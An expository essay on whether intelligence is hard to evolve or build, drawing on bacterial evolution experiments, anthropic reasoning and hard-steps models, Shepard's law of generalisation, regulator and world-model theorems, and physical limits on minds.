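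### A replay with bacteria

Biologists can rerun the history of bacteria, but not of animals. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain, kept them in identical conditions and regularly froze samples. The bacteria fed on glucose, but the liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, but the other 11 did not.

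The successful population might have had one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred at any time, or the decisive mutation might have worked only in bacteria that already carried certain others. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by thawing samples from different points in that population's history and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among more than 17 trillion cells grown from the original ancestor and from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. Some earlier mutation had therefore made this ability easier to evolve, without being enough to produce it.

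The experiment clearly shows that history can determine whether an ability evolves, even in populations with the same ancestor and surroundings. Intelligence could likewise depend on earlier changes that had nothing to do with intelligence at the time. But an ability that is unlikely to evolve in any one lineage can still be likely to evolve in at least one of many. If 50 independent lineages each had a one in 12 chance of evolving it, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one would. Powell and Mariscal also warn that such experiments may reveal little about large-scale changes in complex organisms, which take far longer.

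### What repetition shows about intelligence

Apes, crows and octopuses together are good evidence that natural selection can turn a simple nervous system into one that solves unfamiliar problems. This apparently did not require luck unique to our lineage after it split from theirs. Crows and octopuses are especially valuable evidence because humans could have existed to study these animals even if they had not become clever.

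The evidence about how an intelligent brain must work is weaker. Maria Tosches, who studies the development of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates", but called the possibilities outside that group "a wild west". Finding a detailed mechanism that octopuses, crows and apes share but their common ancestor lacked would be much stronger evidence that intelligence tends to need that mechanism.

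Only one lineage has language, science and technology that builds up over generations, so convergence does not show that human-level abilities are similarly easy to evolve. Some particular human achievements have parallels in other lineages. Klimentidis (2012), in *On the Limits of Diversity*, a review of McGhee's book on convergent evolution, notes that several groups of organisms developed farming long ago. But ants that grow fungus have evolved one complicated routine, and they cannot use it to work out how to grow something else. Evolution can therefore produce a behaviour repeatedly without producing the general ability that led humans to it.

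A single origin does not prove that human-level intelligence was improbable either. Powell and Mariscal give the example of light-sensitive cells, which may have evolved only once but might still evolve in most histories of life. The first species to develop advanced technology might also prevent others from developing it, or other lineages might develop it given more time. These possibilities could explain why there is only one case, but they don't provide the evidence of repeatability that a second case would. Conway Morris's expectation that something like a human would evolve again therefore extrapolates from abilities that crows and octopuses have to abilities they lack.

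## What our own existence shows about how hard intelligence is to produce

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved on Earth only once. Several writers have argued that this one success is a good reason to expect engineers to produce it too. The strength of this argument depends partly on whether Earth was typical or very lucky. People cannot tell which just from the fact that they exist, because they would observe that fact in either case.

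### The evolutionary argument

In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the intelligence evolution had already produced "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people mastered it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

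Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote both versions and rebuild the argument with four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, it was not hard for evolution to do so.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence without extreme difficulty.
4. If engineers can do that, they probably will before too long.

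They also consider a version of the argument in which engineers rerun evolution on computers, but they doubt that computers will be fast enough for it to work.

The first premise is well established, and Shulman and Bostrom grant the fourth. The third needs support from outside biology, because engineers and evolution search in different ways. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points out that evolution has enormous populations and many generations, while people have theories and can plan ahead. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were all easier for people than for evolution. If engineers usually search much more efficiently, the difficulty of evolving something is an upper bound on the difficulty of building it. But someone confident enough in engineers hardly needs the evolutionary argument, because such engineers might solve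 even problems that evolution could solve only by extraordinary luck.

The second premise is the disputed one. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10^1000 does. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so in the second scenario we would almost certainly be alone in it. Yet in both scenarios, every civilisation that evolved would find that evolution had produced it. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places that produced observers.

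Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins find their way by echoes, but people could easily have evolved on a planet where no animal did. Sonar's presence on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would not expect to find it here. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sonar evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets that have observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Finding human-level intelligence on Earth does not provide the same kind of evidence, because any observers like us would find it on their own planet.

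### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with an example in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people. You know how the experiment works and that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

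According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. Suppose the class includes everyone God creates. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. But everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, compared with only 1% of people if it landed tails. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

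The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage, because those rooms are occupied either way.

| Rule | Before learning the room number | After learning it is one of the first ten |
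|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely as tails |
| Self-sampling plus self-indication | Tails 100 times as likely as heads | Heads and tails equally likely |

The two rules have very different implications for the second premise. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is no evidence either way, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, someone who starts out thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely should conclude that easy evolution is 10^1000 times as likely, because it leads to that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that a believer in self-indication should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured hard evolution by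 a trillion trillion to one.

Self-indication does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as one can imagine. If intelligence usually arose within a few million years, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If it were common and tended to spread, we would probably see signs of it, or aliens might have settled Earth before we evolved. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues that something must make it extremely unlikely for any given piece of dead matter to give rise to lasting life that spreads through space. He calls the combined obstacles the Great Filter. Self-indication favours putting most of the filter after the evolution of intelligence, because there can then be more civilisations at our stage. For example, travel between stars might be impractical, or civilisations might destroy themselves.

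One of Shulman's illustrations makes self-indication look like common sense. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one number from the directory if it lands heads, or 100 numbers if it lands tails. If the show calls you, you should suspect tails. But if it hadn't called, you would still have existed and could have noticed, whereas no one can notice that they don't exist. Critics can therefore accept the reasoning about the phone call and reject it about existence.

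The main objection to self-indication is that it leads to strong conclusions about the world with almost no evidence. Anyone who assigns a tiny probability to an infinite universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. It would also be hard to refute a theory that every planet has an immense number of copies on "other planes". And because simulated people could vastly outnumber biological ones, self-indication can turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty.

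The results of self-sampling depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In the coin example, if the class includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the room number is no longer evidence for heads. Self-sampling also leads to the doomsday argument, in which people infer from their early place in human history that there will probably not be many more humans. Some philosophers adopted self-indication partly to avoid that conclusion.

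Neither rule is secure enough to settle the second premise by itself. But people who use self-sampling can still learn from facts that could have been otherwise, such as when humans appeared and that crows and octopuses evolved their abilities separately. Nobody knows, though, whether a brain like a crow's could be developed into one that matches a human's.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time people took to appear on Earth was about the same length as the Earth's habitable period. People appeared roughly 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and Carter took the habitable period to be the Sun's main lifetime of about ten billion years. Biology determines the first timescale and nuclear physics the second, so one might have expected either to be thousands of times longer than the other.

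Carter compared the time intelligence typically takes to evolve, if nothing cuts the process short, with the lifetime of the Sun. If it typically takes far less time, people should have appeared much earlier. If it takes about the same time, that would be a strange coincidence. The remaining possibility is that it typically takes far longer. Most planets would then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolved. On the few exceptions, it would have evolved while the planet was still habitable, so observers would always find that their evolution took roughly as long as their star lasts. Carter concluded that beings like us are rare.

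This reasoning assumes that nothing delayed the appearance of humans. Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason for a long delay, but geologists have since challenged that assumption.

### Picking locks against the clock

Carter suggested that the long wait came from one or two hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) develops the idea with a comparison to picking locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, how long each lock took would be a good guide to its difficulty. But suppose everyone who tries has only an hour for all five, and you hear only about the people who succeed. In a typical success, the two easiest locks take about their usual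 times, and the other three take roughly a quarter of an hour each. Even a lock that normally took a million years would take about as long as the other hard ones, because anyone who spent longer on it would have failed.

If a step has the same tiny chance of happening every year, and probably won't happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable, the chance that it has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t. Among planets where it does happen within the habitable period T, the share where it has happened by t is therefore about t/T. The difficulty of the step cancels out, so a step that succeeds on one planet in a thousand has the same timing, where it succeeds, as a step that succeeds on one in a trillion.

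If n hard steps have to happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by t is proportional to t^n. Among the planets that complete them within T, the share that have finished by t is therefore

(t/T)^n.

More recent estimates give the Earth a much shorter habitable period than Carter assumed. If that period is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, people arrived after 4.4 billion years, 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that completed them in time would have done so this early.

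| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish in the first 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 100 | About 1 in 5 billion |

If intelligence requires n hard steps within a habitable period of length T, the average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). For four steps that is 1.1 billion years, the amount we seem to have. Watson (2008) also gives four as a best guess. Shulman treats seven as roughly the limit, but seven steps would still give a 21% chance of having at least that much time left, which is unremarkable, and even 12 steps are hard to exclude. If the model is right, the timing does rule out hundreds of hard steps.

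The model also implies that more than one hard step is unlikely to be recent. If the last step has just finished, each of the others is equally likely to have happened at any point in the previous 4.4 billion years. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 6 million years ago, which is 0.14% of that time. If there were seven hard steps, the chance that any of the first six happened within those 6 million years is about 0.8%. So at most one hard step probably separates us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. Shulman extends the claim back to the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago. The same calculation gives a 7% to 11% chance that a second hard step has happened since then.

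This matters for AI because it counts against the pessimistic idea that human thought depends on a long series of improbable inventions made since our ancestors were apes. Shulman also concludes that once AI is as capable as a chimpanzee, people might have little warning before human-level AI arrives.

But the model limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step between apes and humans could be arbitrarily improbable. Some kinds of bad luck also cannot be detected from the timing. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear usually cannot develop into a human-level brain and prevents other kinds from evolving. Intelligence would then be rare, yet the timing would look normal on the planets where it did evolve.

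The claim about recent steps is weaker if progress can be lost. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, extend Carter's model to include catastrophes that can undo a transition. Where these are frequent, intelligence is most likely to evolve if the remaining steps follow quickly, before the next catastrophe. Hard steps could then be more numerous and closer together than the simple model implies. Shulman and Bostrom consider the same problem and think that, at plausible rates of catastrophe, it makes much less difference than one might expect.

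### How improbable the steps might be

The hard-steps model assumes that some steps are hard. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates how hard each of four transitions was from the dates when they happened. The transitions are the origins of life, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. The analysis starts with almost no assumptions about how long each should take, and gives the same probability to every order of magnitude from about the time bacteria take to divide up to 10^19 years. It then updates these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the fact that nobody could observe a planet where any of the transitions had failed to happen in time.

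In the main four-step calculation, the probability that intelligent life had more than a 1% chance of evolving while the Earth was habitable fell from 18% to 0.03%. The probability that its chance was below 1 in 10^24 rose from 29% to 89%. If life elsewhere needs similar transitions, we could easily be the only civilisation in the observable universe.

These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The dates are strong evidence against very short expected waits, because a transition that usually takes a million years would be very unlikely to take a billion. But they cannot distinguish an expected wait of a trillion years from one of a quintillion, because the timing would look the same on any planet where the transition happened. The probability given to extremely long waits therefore depends on the upper limit of the range assumed at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate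 that in a three-step model, they would have to cap the expected wait for each step at about 40 billion years to leave even a 10% probability that intelligent life had a better than one in ten chance of arising. They consider such a cap unrealistic, since a transition might require a rare combination of many separate changes. Still, they have much better evidence that intelligence was unlikely than that it was unlikely by 24 orders of magnitude.

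Discovering that a transition happened twice would greatly change the result. Multicellular organisms are thought to have evolved independently more than 40 times, so that step can't be astronomically improbable. Finding life that began separately from ours would be similar evidence that the origin of life isn't either. Adopting the self-indication assumption would reverse the conclusion, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject it for much the same reasons as its other critics.

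### Whether the environment set the pace

The calculation also assumes that each transition was equally likely in every year once the previous one had happened. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that humans appeared late because Earth was unsuitable for them earlier. For much of Earth's history, the atmosphere contained almost no oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, and oxygen seems to have stayed above that only for the last 400 million years or so. On this view, humans could not have lived on Earth for long during the first 91% of its history. Animals and eukaryotes need much less oxygen, but they probably could not have lived during the first half of that history either.

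Mills and colleagues also question whether a transition that seems to have happened only once must have been improbable. Other cases may have died out and left no trace. For example, biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired the ability to photosynthesise directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if these had died out in the distant past, nobody would know that the transition had happened twice.

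Another possibility is that the first success prevented later ones. The first organisms to make oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted any that were starting to do the same. Their oxygen also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, which made a second origin of life much less likely, even if the first had been easy. Humans may likewise have prevented other species from becoming as intelligent. Mills and colleagues doubt that there was a distinct step to human intelligence, since other animals also use tools, solve problems and learn from others.

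They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to be likely. If the air on most planets with life never gains much oxygen, the improbable steps are geological instead of biological, and intelligence is still rare.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any particular transition might have been waiting for the right environment, but objects that this leaves two other facts unexplained. One is that the sky seems empty. Mills and colleagues answer that people have searched so little of it that most researchers in the field do not find the silence puzzling. The other is that the great transitions seem to be spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, with gaps about as long as the time that remains. Hard steps explain this spacing naturally, and Hanson thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence without them.

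The even spacing is weaker evidence than it appears. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. But the model implies only that the gaps are equal on average. On any one planet, their standard deviation should be about 85% of the average if there are five steps. The candidates are therefore more evenly spaced than one would expect from the model, perhaps because some researchers have required candidates to be well spaced.

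Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two explanations. Some steps were improbable, but after each of them the Earth needed a long time to change before the next one was possible. If these delays add up to D, the expected time of the last step is

(nT + D)/(n + 1).

If people arrived 80% of the way through a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, the best fit is four hard steps without delays, or between two and three with 1.5 billion years of delays. Watson suggests that the hard steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the origin of eukaryotes and the origin of humans. Humans are on the list because a species capable of technology could apparently have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. That is a reason to think that human intelligence does not arise quickly once there are animals, but a long series of ordinary changes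 could also have taken that long.

Astronomers may be able to test these ideas by studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, atmospheres made rich in oxygen by it should be very rare, whereas Mills and colleagues' view implies that they should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can also build up without life, so Watson recommends looking for it together with gases such as methane.

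### What this means for building intelligence

None of this affects the claim that a machine can match human intelligence, insofar as that claim rests on humans as an existence proof. Our existence shows that human-level intelligence is possible, even if it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000.

Selection effects weaken the argument that intelligent machines should be easy to build because brains were easy to evolve. But what was hard for evolution may not be hard for engineers. If the improbable steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, intelligence could be almost unique in the universe and still be fairly easy to build, since engineers with computers don't have to repeat either step. Shulman's analysis left open two cases that were more troubling for an engineer in 2012. The first neurons might have been exceptionally well suited to developing into intelligent brains, or there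 might have been one very hard step between clever animals and humans.

Engineers have since provided more direct evidence. Shulman defined AI as systems that can learn to do almost any task people can, including scientific and economic work. Machines now write software, do mathematical research and do much other work of this kind, which shows that much of what this definition covers is feasible without any inference from the history of life. This evidence also avoids the selection effect, because people would have existed to see the result even if every attempt to build such machines had failed. For tasks that machines still cannot do, their recent progress is a better guide to what is feasible than the evolutionary argument.

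The engineers' success does not show that the second premise was true, because they borrowed from neurons and human writing, which evolution and human culture had already produced. Intelligence may have been extremely hard to evolve but much easier to build once there were intelligent beings to learn from.

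## Deriving general claims from mathematical and physical constraints

The evolutionary argument infers what engineers can do from what happened on Earth, but people can also reach general claims without starting from cases. They state a condition, prove that anything meeting it must have some feature, and use animals only to check the result. For example, any bird or aeroplane in steady level flight must produce lift equal to its weight. This follows from the laws of motion, so it would also hold for a flying animal on another planet. By Mariscal's scope rule, such a claim applies wherever its premises hold. It is less clear whether minds are subject to constraints as strict and informative as this one.

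### Shepard's law of generalisation

An animal that falls ill after eating a red berry has to decide whether to eat a slightly darker one. Psychologists use "generalisation" for treating a new stimulus like a familiar one. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed a single law for it. If d is the psychological distance between two stimuli, meaning how different they are to the animal, the probability that a response learned to one will carry over to the other is

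g(d) = e^(−d/k),

where the constant k determines how slowly generalisation fades. Each further step of the same size cuts the probability by the same proportion. If it is 50% at one unit of distance, it is 25% at two units and 12.5% at three.

Psychological distance can differ from physical distance. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people find them more similar to each other than to green. Shepard therefore estimated psychological distances from the responses using multidimensional scaling, which arranges the stimuli as points in a space with as few dimensions as possible, so that pairs that animals treat more similarly lie closer together.

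Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, shows the results for colours. One set of data came from a 1956 experiment on pigeons, and the other from a 1954 study in which people judged how similar 14 pure colours were. An exponential curve with one adjustable constant fits both. The method constructs the distances from the same responses, but it uses only their order, and Shepard reports checking that the shape of the curve comes from the data rather than from the method. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, list similar findings for speech sounds and the sizes of circles.

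Shepard also offered an explanation without referring to brains or to evolution on Earth. Suppose the poisonous kind of berry occupies some region of the animal's psychological space. The animal knows that the region includes the berry it ate, but not where the region lies or how large it is. The probability that a second berry is poisonous is then the probability that a region that includes the first berry also includes the second.

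Suppose that, in one dimension, the regions are intervals in random positions, and the animal knows only their average length, k. The distribution of lengths that assumes the least beyond this average is exponential, so an interval's chance of continuing for another unit doesn't depend on how far it already extends. The chance that an interval covering the first berry reaches a second at distance d is therefore exactly e^(−d/k).

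Other assumptions about size give different curves. If the average length is 10, the chances that the region also covers the second berry are:

| Assumption about length | Distance 5 | Distance 10 | Distance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Every length up to 20 equally likely | 56% | 25% | 0% |
| Every region exactly 10 long | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Shepard says that any reasonable assumption about size gives a roughly exponential curve. That seems fair for nearby stimuli, but the choice of assumption affects the curve a lot for distant ones.

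The derivation also covers only an animal that has met a single example. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan explain that as an animal learns more, the curve should approach the real pattern of consequences. They simulated this with a small neural network. Rewarding a second stimulus produced a second peak, and withholding reward for a third produced a sharp drop. The network's first curve was exponential, but this does not independently support the law, because Shepard and Kannappan had made the connections weaken exponentially with the size of the regions they represented. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* extends the theory beyond the case of one familiar stimulus and one new one.

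Shepard thinks that things throughout the universe fall into kinds with shared consequences, as chemical elements and compounds do. If so, the law may hold wherever sufficiently advanced life has evolved. Two of the paper's other examples depend partly on conditions on Earth. Hawks and ground squirrels both have internal clocks with a period of about 24 hours. The conservation of angular momentum keeps planets turning steadily, so such clocks could be common elsewhere, but the 24-hour period is specific to Earth. Shepard also suggests that human colour vision has three dimensions because the eye needs that many to correct for the three main ways daylight varies. Daylight on other planets with advanced life may vary similarly, but Shepard calls this a conjecture.

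### Exceptions and rival derivations

The law has exceptions on Earth. Chater and Vitányi note that data from many experiments on how often people confuse stimuli fit a bell-shaped curve, e^(−d²), better than an exponential one. They suggest that this happens when the stimuli are hard to tell apart, whereas the law describes animals that can tell the stimuli apart and must decide whether the difference matters. This explanation is plausible, but it means the law applies less widely than the name "universal" suggests.

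Confusion can also be asymmetric, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. People tend to misremember complex things as simple ones, such as mauve as bright red, more often than the reverse. Researchers dispute whether animals have a psychological space, even for pure tones, and representing a bird as a point in a space leaves out facts such as which of its parts are yellow. Much of the early evidence came from simple, artificial stimuli, but *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) found the exponential pattern in 605,019 human judgments about natural images.

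Chater and Vitányi avoid the need for a psychological space by measuring the distance between two items as the length of the shortest computer program that turns each into the other. A photograph and its negative differ almost everywhere, but a very short program converts one into the other, so they are close. With this measure, they prove that the exponential law holds for almost all pairs of randomly chosen items, if the items can be arbitrarily complex and some program could compute the probabilities of confusing them. The proof does not account for the limited processing capacity of real brains. The result also depends heavily on choosing items at random, because most complex items chosen this way have no pattern, unlike berries or birds.

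In 2018 the cognitive scientist Chris Sims derived the law from efficient coding instead. Any perceptual system can transmit only a limited amount of information, so it has to make some mistakes, and an efficient one makes costly mistakes less often. Information theory implies that in the best possible system, the probability of reporting y when the stimulus is x is proportional to

p(y)e^(−βc),

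where p(y) is how often the system reports y overall, c is the cost of that mistake, and β is larger when the system can transmit more. These premises could cover a camera as well as an animal. They also allow for the bell-shaped results, since an exponential function of cost is a bell-shaped function of distance if cost grows with distance squared. But then the law can fit quite different data depending on what one assumes about costs.

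All three derivations lead to an exponential law, but from different premises. Finding this exponential curve in pigeons therefore doesn't show which premises are true of pigeons, and someone would need to know which ones are to apply the law to aliens or machines.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim that every versatile agent carries a world model has a well-known predecessor. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." A regulator is anything that keeps something under control, as a thermostat does with temperature.

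The theorem proves much less than the paper's title claims. It concerns a regulator that sees the exact state of a system and chooses an action, where the state and action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy. They showed that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the same action, and they counted this mapping from states to actions as a model of the system.

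Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, because a more complicated one could do equally well without the mapping from states to actions. *General agents contain world models* raises a more serious problem: the mapping could assign the same action to every state. If leaving a heater on all day keeps a room's temperature steadiest, a heater stuck on counts as a model of the room. The theorem's definition of "good" is also odd, since a regulator that held a house at exactly freezing point would count as perfect.

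The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that agents with bodies usually lack perfect knowledge of the system's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. People still take the original paper's title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness but accepts that it shows regulation requires an internal model.

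Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement that covers far more systems. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other step by step. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the pair never leaves once inside it. An observer can then list the environment states that might accompany each internal state of the agent. Each list works like a belief. When the agent's sensors change its internal state, the new list always includes the environment's actual new state.

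This theorem has the opposite weakness. It applies to a thermostat, a robot or an animal regulating its own temperature, but the "belief" may be trivial. If an agent has only one internal state, its list includes every acceptable state of the environment, and it never learns anything. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why some artificial creatures perform tasks with no apparent model. They also say the beliefs depend partly on the observer, because different observers can attribute different beliefs to the same agent. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a regulator can predict much.

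### What a versatile agent must know

*General agents contain world models* reaches a stronger conclusion by requiring competence at many goals rather than control of one thing. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of these probabilities.

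A goal can be a chain of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several chains. The theorem describes an agent by the greatest number of subgoals it can handle in a chain, n, and its failure rate, δ. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 25% succeeds at least 60% of the time.

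The theorem says that the agent's behaviour is enough to estimate each probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the true probability is 50%, the largest possible errors, in percentage points, are:

| Failure rate | 11 subgoals | 101 subgoals | 1,001 subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 7 | 2 |
| 50% | 32 | 10 | 3 |
| 90% | 71 | 22 | 7 |

An error of 71 points would make the estimate useless, so an agent that usually fails at short goals may know almost nothing. But an agent that fails at very long goals 90% of the time must still have a fairly accurate model.

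The proof gives a way to recover the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and someone asks a robot to push it 100 times and achieve one of two results, either the door opens at most r times or it opens more than r times. The robot's first action shows which result it is aiming for. "More than r" is the better bet when r is small, and "at most r" is better when r is large. A perfect robot switches at r = 70, so trying different values of r reveals the 70% without looking inside the robot. An imperfect robot may choose either option when their chances are close, so its choices give only a range for the door's probability of opening.

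The result requires goals that take many steps. An agent that cares only about its next step needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not whether it works 51% or 99% of the time. *General agents contain world models* proves that nobody could recover the probabilities from the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind.

A model can also leave out rare events. If something happens 0.1% of the time, a perfect agent that handles 101 subgoals could still have an error of about 0.45 percentage points in its estimate of that probability, more than four times the true value. The agent might therefore behave as if the event were impossible, which could be serious if the event were a disaster.

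Agents that sometimes choose at random must still learn about their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves a similar result for such agents, provided their failure rate is below 50%.

The theorem uses "contain" in a weak sense. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain a world model, because someone could work out the probabilities from its entries, but it would not imagine or simulate anything. *General agents contain world models* acknowledges that it proves only that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof therefore supports the claim that a versatile agent must have this information, but not the claim that it thinks ahead as people do.

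### Limits from physics

Physical laws constrain every intelligent system. In their 2024 paper on the logic of living systems, Solé and colleagues start with the second law of thermodynamics. When an organism repairs itself, it replaces one of many possible damaged states with one of a few working states, which lowers its entropy. The second law requires the entropy of its surroundings to rise by more than the organism's entropy falls. Organisms therefore have to take in low-entropy resources, such as food or sunlight, and release high-entropy waste, usually including heat.

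The same law applies to computation, as the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961. Erasing one bit lowers the entropy of a memory, so it must release heat, at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A human brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at that minimum. This limit covers any brain or computer that erases information, but it is so loose that it implies little about how a mind has to work. Solé and colleagues suggest judging an energy limit's importance by how close organisms come to it, and warn that other constraints, such as the speed of chemical reactions, may be tighter.

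They also discuss a result by the biophysicist Harold Morowitz about chemical cycles. Suppose chemicals in a system keep turning into one another, but the amount of each stays constant. Each chemical must then form as fast as it disappears, which is possible only if some of the reactions form a loop, such as A to B to C to A. Any metabolism in a steady state must therefore contain cycles. But similar physical reasoning applies to hurricanes, which also take in energy and maintain cycles. Features that follow from physics alone may be so widespread that they don't distinguish living things, let alone intelligent ones, from other physical systems.

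More specific claims tend to need more than physics. Solé and colleagues argue that life needs a molecule that can store a large variety of instructions and be copied. In 1927, before researchers discovered the structure of DNA in 1953, the biologist Nikolai Koltsov concluded that heredity must depend on giant double-stranded molecules, with each strand serving as a template for copying. His prediction is better evidence for this kind of reasoning than an explanation invented afterwards would be, but it has been confirmed only for life on Earth.

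Solé and colleagues propose that computation in cognition depends on thresholds, as when a neuron fires only if its combined input is strong enough. This may prove to be a general principle, but they offer it as a step towards a theory and don't claim to have derived it. Artificial neural networks are weak independent support for it because they imitate neurons. The biologist François Jacob, whom they quote, thought that new constraints appear as complexity increases, so evolution has no general law. If he was right, physical limits are a poor guide to anything as complex as a mind.

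### Minsky on alien minds

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that people could probably communicate with intelligent aliens, if the aliens cooperated, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. He reasoned that because of these limits, aliens would need ways to represent objects, causes and goals, to break hard problems into easier ones, and to remember what had worked.

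A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion (2^50) possible combinations of them. A creature that treated every scene as an indivisible whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. Grouping features into objects would let it recognise familiar objects in a new scene.

Minsky's second argument is that some useful ideas have no simple alternatives. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, began listing all possible Turing machines, which are very simple abstract computers, starting with those with the fewest rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one longer, which is a form of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind that developed by searching through simple processes would come across arithmetic early.

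It would also be our arithmetic, because nobody can change arithmetic slightly and keep it useful. Someone who left out the number 4 and said that two plus two is 5 would have to change the other numbers to stay consistent, and would end up with ordinary arithmetic under different names. If they instead made 139 equal to 145, then 6 would equal 0 and four plus five would equal 3, which would make the system useless for counting sheep.

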